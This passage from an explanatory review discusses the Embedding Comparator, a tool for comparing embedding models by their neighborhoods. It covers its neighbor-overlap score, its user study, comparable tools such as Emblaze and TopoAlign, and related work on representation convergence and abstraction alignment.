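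Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They consider the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction coarse, because ten neighbors are about 1% of 1,024 items. They accept that the remaining overlap among 15 million items is far above chance. But identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so above-chance overlap is not enough to show convergence.

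In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that earlier comparisons had mixed up two things, the scale of the structure and whether distances had to match. They compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items in each model. Agreement on these links also rose with model size after the correction for chance, which they took as evidence of convergence beyond local neighborhoods. Both this agreement and neighbor overlap weakened sharply once the lengths of the links had to match as well.

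In October, Shi and colleagues disputed parts of all these interpretations. About 88% of the links that the trees shared joined an item to its nearest neighbor, so the trees mostly repeated the neighbor score at k = 1. The loss of the CKA trend could come from applying the correction to the best-matching layers. When they chose the layers in advance, the trend kept its direction in all four families of language models they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

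They also attribute the fall that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to a change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbors in a larger collection lie closer to the query. But in their own measurements, the fall depended on the models. As a collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical image-text score at k = 10 dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085, while scores between language models that differed only in their random seed hardly changed. The fall is therefore still evidence that image and text models agree less on fine detail, even though a score at a fixed k measures different things in collections of different sizes.

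### Reading a single score

The most practical lesson for users of the Embedding Comparator is to think of k as a share of the vocabulary. Shi and colleagues found that typical scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other when the neighbor lists covered the same share of the data. To match the 6,121-word comparison, the emoji would need a k of about 5 instead of 50. Chance LNS would then be about 0.4% in both comparisons. But with five neighbors the score has only six possible values, and many emoji would probably tie at 0.

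A single score is also much noisier than an average. An average of five shared neighbors across all 670 emoji would be good evidence of some agreement, because chance variation mostly averages out, but five for one emoji could easily be chance. Eight would be a more reasonable threshold for an emoji chosen in advance, since an emoji with unrelated neighborhoods in the two embeddings would reach it only 2.6% of the time. However, the tool ranks all 670, and about 17 would reach eight by chance.

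Even a score well above chance may reflect only a shared category. Suppose that 100 of the emoji are faces, and that both representations keep the faces together but disagree completely on which faces are most alike. Each face's 50 neighbors would be drawn at random from the other 99 faces. The two lists would share about 25, for an LNS of 34%, not far below the highest scores in the emoji case. Lowering k from 50 to 10 would help distinguish this from closer agreement. The lists would share only about one face, and LNS would fall to about 5%, whereas representations that agreed on which faces are most alike would still score much higher.

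## Whether the tool helps people, and how it compares with others

Boggust and colleagues chose the models for their case studies and wrote up the findings themselves, so the cases show what a well-prepared user can learn from the Embedding Comparator. To see how first-time users would manage, they asked 15 people to compare the same two embeddings twice, once with the tool and once in a Jupyter notebook, a document in which programmers run short pieces of code and see the results underneath.

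### The study

All 15 participants had compared embeddings before. Eight were graduate students, four were machine-learning engineers and three were postdoctoral researchers. They worked with the HistWords vectors for the 1800s and the 1990s, since comparing older with newer English takes no specialist knowledge. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes, split evenly between the tool and the notebook. The order was random, with seven people starting with the tool and eight with the notebook. Participants thought aloud. At the end of each half, they listed the similarities and differences they had found and said what they would do if they had the original models and data.

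Boggust and colleagues then reviewed the recordings and counted insights and theories. An insight was any remark that the two models represented a word or type of word in meaningfully similar or different ways. Noticing that "gay" had moved from "happy" to "homosexual" counted, and so did noticing a meaningful cluster in a projection. A theory was a possible explanation for an insight, or a wish to look at the original data or models to understand it.

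| Measure | Tool: mean (standard deviation) | Notebook: mean (standard deviation) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to first insight | 1:16 (1:20) | 8:13 (7:54) | 0.003 |
| Number of insights | 10.7 (6.6) | 4.1 (3.3) | 0.004 |
| Number of theories | 1.7 (1.6) | 0.3 (0.5) | 0.001 |

The p-values come from paired t-tests, which compare each person's result with the tool to the same person's result in the notebook. The tests were one-tailed, so they could only detect a difference in the tool's favor. Two-tailed p-values would be twice as large but still below 0.01, so the conclusions would be the same. The size of the benefit is much less certain because there were only 15 people. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the p-values, are about 2 to 11 extra insights per person and about 2 to 12 minutes saved before the first insight.

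The earlier start explains only part of the difference in insights. If each half left 30 minutes for exploring, then after the first insight the average participant would have had another every three minutes with the tool and every seven minutes in the notebook.

### How fair a test the notebook was

Boggust and colleagues chose the notebook because it matched how their interviewees usually worked. They supplied code for plotting projections and printing a word's nearest neighbors, and they encouraged participants to use their own code or any other software.

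Even so, nine participants mostly guessed which words might have changed and looked up their neighbors. The interviewees had worried about this same hand-picking. One participant said, "because I am Arab, I want to look at [the word] Arab". Others tried summary statistics, clustering or rankings, which gave some insight but took careful planning and tedious coding. The notebook was more flexible than the tool, though, and one participant used it to compute the average spread of a cluster, which the tool cannot do.

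Another participant, who had never seen the tool, wrote a neighbor-overlap score much like LNS in the notebook, but the code was too slow for more than 40 words. Boggust and colleagues take this as a sign that the score is intuitive, which seems fair. It also suggests a harder test for the tool. The tool offered a ranking of every word and a display for browsing the results, while the starter code offered neither. Comparing the tool with a notebook that already had all the words sorted by LNS would have separated the benefit of the display from that of the ranking. One participant said that the "main thing that was useful" was having the tool put everything in order. If most people agreed, a short script could provide much of the benefit without the dominoes or the linked plots.

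The counts also don't measure whether the insights were correct. Ten participants remarked that numbers or religious words had kept their meanings, but numbers would probably look stable in any such comparison. Four people suggested that a word's frequency affects its stability, and four that words used in many contexts are more likely to differ between the models. These ideas resemble two of the laws of semantic change that Dubossarsky and colleagues traced largely to embedding methods and word frequency. They are reasonable as theories about embeddings but doubtful as theories about the history of English, and the counts don't distinguish between the two. The counts also include questions about the data, such as which genres the books belonged to.

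Some participants used the tool to test an idea. One noticed that "content" was close to "satisfied" in one model and to "substances" in the other, and wondered whether both models had learned both senses but k was too small to show it. The participant raised k, found that the neighborhoods were still very different, and proposed instead that one collection contained more scientific text.

Both halves also used the same vectors, so people carried what they learned in the first half into the second. Someone who had already seen "aids" in the tool could look it up immediately in the notebook, or might not bother to mention it again. Randomizing the order balances out ordinary practice, but not carryover that is stronger in one order than in the other. Comparing only the first halves would avoid this problem, but would leave just seven people in one group and eight in the other. Boggust and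 colleagues report averages for the two orders combined.

They also recruited everyone through an open call within their own organization, and they counted insights from recordings that showed which method was in use. Participants' goodwill and the counters' hopes for the tool could both have widened the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of the seven-minute difference in time to first insight. The tool very probably helps experienced people find changed words faster than they would with ordinary notebook code. The study is much weaker evidence that they understand the models better as a result, and it did not compare the tool with any competing tools.

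### More measures, more models, more points

The most similar tool, *embComp* (Heimerl, Kralj and colleagues, 2019), appeared at almost the same time. It also compares two embeddings by their neighborhoods, but uses four measures instead of one. The first, overlap, is the number of shared neighbors. The display shows its distribution for many neighborhood sizes at once, so users don't have to try each size separately.

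The second measure, spread, supplies something that LNS leaves out, which is how far the lost neighbors have gone. It takes an object's n nearest neighbors in one embedding and finds the worst rank that any of them has in the other:

$$\mathrm{spread}_{1 \to 2}(n, i) = \max_{j \in N_1(i)} \mathrm{rank}_2(j; i)$$

The spread is a maximum, so its weakness is that a single stray neighbor can determine it. At n = 5, the spread is 6 if a word's fifth neighbor drops to sixth place, but 4,000 if it drops to 4,000th. The other two measures describe each embedding separately. They are the distance to each neighbor and local density, which is the number of objects within a radius based on that embedding's average neighbor distance.

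In one example, Heimerl and colleagues compared two embeddings of 5,402 authors of visualization papers, both built from a co-authorship network. They selected the authors who had at most 2 of their 15 neighbors in common between the two embeddings and found that these authors had very few publications. One method, node2vec, had placed them near other poorly connected authors, while the other, deepwalk, had scattered them among unrelated people. This explains the difference more fully than a low overlap score could. However, users of Heimerl and colleagues' tool have to learn several views and work down from summaries to individual objects, whereas the Embedding Comparator opens with specific words and their neighbors.

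Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022) criticize the Embedding Comparator's side-by-side layout in *Emblaze*, a paper presented at the same conference. They argue that two plots with thousands of points each, distorted in different ways, are tiring and confusing to compare, and that the layout usually limits users to two models. Emblaze instead uses a single animated plot, in which points move from their positions in one model to their positions in the next. They cite studies in which people read animated charts less accurately than small multiples and had trouble spotting points that moved unusually. To address this, they add a trail behind each point, which is wider and darker if more of the point's neighbors have changed. They also rotate and scale the projections to match one another, which affects the picture but not the neighbor lists.

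Their other criticism is that LNS can miss words that move as a group. Suppose that 60 wine words move together from the neighborhood of farming to that of leisure. At k = 50, each word's neighbors could all be other wine words, and if those neighbors were the same in both models, every wine word would score 1. Raising k to 100 would add 41 words from outside the group to each word's neighbors, and LNS would fall to 0.42 if all of those had changed. Emblaze, which uses 100 neighbors by default, looks for such groups by clustering points that gained and lost the same neighbors, and suggests them to the user.

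Emblaze runs inside a notebook, so users can select points in the plot, analyze them with their own code and return to the plot. This would suit the participant who wanted to measure a cluster's spread. There is less evidence that it helps people, though. Three experts each spent two to two and a half hours on their own data, without trying another method for comparison, and Sivaraman and colleagues say this was not a comprehensive evaluation. The sessions did produce some useful findings. One expert compared five UMAP projections of 1,500 pieces of mammograms, made from the same vectors with different random starts. A piece labeled as a lesion was among the normal tissue in four of the five, and the expert concluded that the label was probably wrong. All three experts liked the suggested groups, but at first none of them understood the colored stripes that summarize change across models.

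In *MECpace*, Joshi, Zinjarde and Humayoun (2025) address the comparison of more than two models. Their tool uses parallel coordinates, a chart in which each model can have its own vertical axis and a line can follow an object across all of them. A separate view compares pairs. Boggust and colleagues had listed comparisons of many models as future work. Their historical case shows the need for it, since five decades make ten pairs and the Embedding Comparator shows one pair at a time.

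In *Embedding Atlas*, Ren, Hohman and colleagues (2025) present a tool from Apple that puts scale and convenience first. It draws up to 4 million points smoothly on a laptop. A user can drag in a file of wine reviews, and the tool will compute the embeddings, label the clusters and link the plot to charts of price or country. This is much easier than adding a model to the Embedding Comparator, but Embedding Atlas is made for exploring a single embedding space. Ren and colleagues suggest comparing datasets by loading them together and coloring the points by source, though they acknowledge that this gives no side-by-side view. They had not yet done a user study.

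### How recent work uses the tool

Two papers from 2026 cite the Embedding Comparator and take different approaches. In *TopoAlign*, Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues borrow from its projection views but argue that neighbor scores and other distance-based measures reveal little about a space's overall shape. They summarize each space as a mapper graph. To build it, they compute a number for every vector, usually its length, and divide the range of these numbers into overlapping intervals. They then cluster the objects in each interval, draw a node for each cluster, and link any two nodes that share objects. TopoAlign shows the graphs for two models side by side and searches for parts that contain the same objects.

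Yan and colleagues used it to follow the language model BERT as it learned to label the roles of words such as prepositions. After two rounds of training, one part of the graph mixed two uses of "like", as in "it seems like it's healthier" and "I felt like I was in heaven", and the model labeled 64.5% of those cases correctly. After six rounds, the two uses were in separate parts and accuracy was 100%. LNS could show that the neighbors of these words had changed, but users would have to work out themselves that one group had split in two.

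This extra structure depends on many more choices than a single k, including the number of intervals, their overlap and the clustering settings. In the BERT example, one part of the earlier graph first appeared as seven matches, which merged into one when Yan and colleagues changed the weights. They present the matches as starting points for exploration, not as the single best answer. Five researchers who tried TopoAlign found the matching helpful, though one misread the positions of nodes as a sign of closeness. Yan and colleagues describe this feedback as first impressions. Their tool compares only two models at a time.

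Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KG-Neighbor*, cite the Embedding Comparator only as background and change the neighborhoods themselves. Their starting point is that objects can be close in an embedding without being related in content. They had a language model extract simple facts from each text or image description, and then shortened the distance between items that shared facts:

$$D'(i,j) = D(i,j)\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,S(i,j)\bigr)$$

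Here D is the original distance, S is the similarity (from 0 to 1) of the two sets of facts, and α sets how much the facts count. The new neighbors then determine the projection. Kim and colleagues tested this on four datasets, each with a weaker and a stronger embedding model. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well clusters in the projection matched known categories. At the best α for each case, the match improved by 0.29 on average for the weaker models but only 0.04 for the stronger ones.

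Such neighborhoods may be better for exploring a collection but would be a poor basis for comparing models. Adding the same facts to both models would probably increase the overlap between their neighborhoods, even though the models themselves had not changed. Someone choosing between models needs to see each model's neighbors as they are, including the bad ones, and the Embedding Comparator shows them.

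In one of their checks, a question about copying files "back to svn", a version-control system, was labeled "osx", while all 15 of its neighbors in the projection were labeled "svn". The question belonged with these neighbors and had been mislabeled. An odd-looking neighborhood may therefore be a reason to check the data before blaming the model.

### Satyanarayan on people and machines

*Embedding Comparator* bases its case for the tool mainly on speed and coverage. Arvind Satyanarayan, who leads the MIT Visualization Group, describes a broader aim in an undated talk abstract on Northeastern University's website. He contrasts "automating people out of the equation" with using computers to augment human intellect. He writes that for people and machines to work together well, they must share a representation of the task that systems can reason about and people can easily manipulate. One of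 his two examples is using visualization to uncover the abstractions learned by GoogLeNet, a network that classifies images.

Satyanarayan's interest in interpretability began before the Embedding Comparator. In 2018, as a visiting researcher at Google Brain, he co-wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) with Chris Olah and others. The article argues that researchers usually study interpretability techniques in isolation, and that explaining networks takes both deep abstractions and rich interfaces, which existing work rarely combined. In an announcement with the same title, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) ask, "how do neural networks do what they do?" The Embedding Comparator fits this approach well, with its neighbor score as the abstraction and its dominoes as the interface. This connection is an interpretation, since Boggust and colleagues cite the 2018 article only in passing,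 as an example of work on saliency, the study of which parts of an input matter to a model.

Satyanarayan's more recent statements focus on agency, people's ability to decide and interpret for themselves. On its website, MIT Visualization Group, his group asks how computation can amplify cognition and creativity "while respecting our agency". In a 2025 profile, MIT News' *A human-centered approach to data visualization*, he gives the example of charts for blind readers. A written caption conveys only a few points that someone else has selected, so readers can't use it to answer a different question. His group therefore built a system that lets people who use screen readers move from an overview down to single data points. He has the same concern about generative AI, and asks how people can avoid losing "the parts of the work we find most interesting". He and Graham Jones had earlier written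 about agency and generative AI in a white paper, *Intelligence as Agency* (Satyanarayan and Jones, 2024).

A single similarity score for two models gives users one measurement and no way to explore further. Ranked dominoes give them more freedom, though the ranking still determines which words they see first. In the user study, 13 of the 15 participants also searched for their own words, and 11 changed k, so most went beyond the opening lists. However, the study did not measure agency, and these figures don't show whether people felt more in control than in the notebook, where they could run any analysis they could program.

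### From a second model to human concepts

The Embedding Comparator treats neither model as the standard for the other. It can show that "bore" moved from "carry" to "dull", but the user has to decide whether that is an improvement. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), including Satyanarayan, try to leave less of that judgment to the user by comparing a model with a written-down version of human knowledge instead of a second model.

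This takes the form of a graph that links specific concepts to broader ones, such as "rose" to "flower". Existing examples include the WordNet dictionary and the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. For each input, the method places the model's probability for every possible answer on the matching concept and adds the probabilities up through the graph. The value of a concept n is then

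$$v(n) = \sum_{o \,\in\, \mathrm{below}(n)} p(o)$$

where below(n) contains every possible answer that is n itself or a more specific kind of n. Suppose that a classifier looks at a photo of a rose and gives 0.45 to "rose", 0.40 to "tulip", 0.10 to "poppy" and 0.05 to "motorcycle". It is unsure of the species, but "flower" gets 0.95. If the 0.40 had gone to "motorcycle" instead of "tulip", "flower" would get only 0.55. The top answer is equally uncertain in both cases, but only the first kind of confusion makes sense to a person.

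Averaging these values over a dataset shows how much of a model's confusion disappears one level up, which concepts it mixes up most often and how specific its answers tend to be. Most of one image classifier's mistakes did not fit the human categories. It had grouped objects by visual features such as color, while the categories were based on biology and use.

The method assumes that a model confuses the things it represents as similar, so it uses the model's outputs as a stand-in for its internal representations. In *Embedding Comparator*, Boggust and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically while representing their inputs differently. Comparing outputs would miss such a difference, which the earlier tool can reveal by comparing neighbors.

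The human graph can also be wrong, or at least debatable. Four medical experts used the method to check the diagnosis codes people had assigned in MIMIC-III, a large set of hospital records, and found places where the coding did not follow the World Health Organization's classification. Some mismatches pointed to known problems in the classification itself, some of which the organization had recently addressed.
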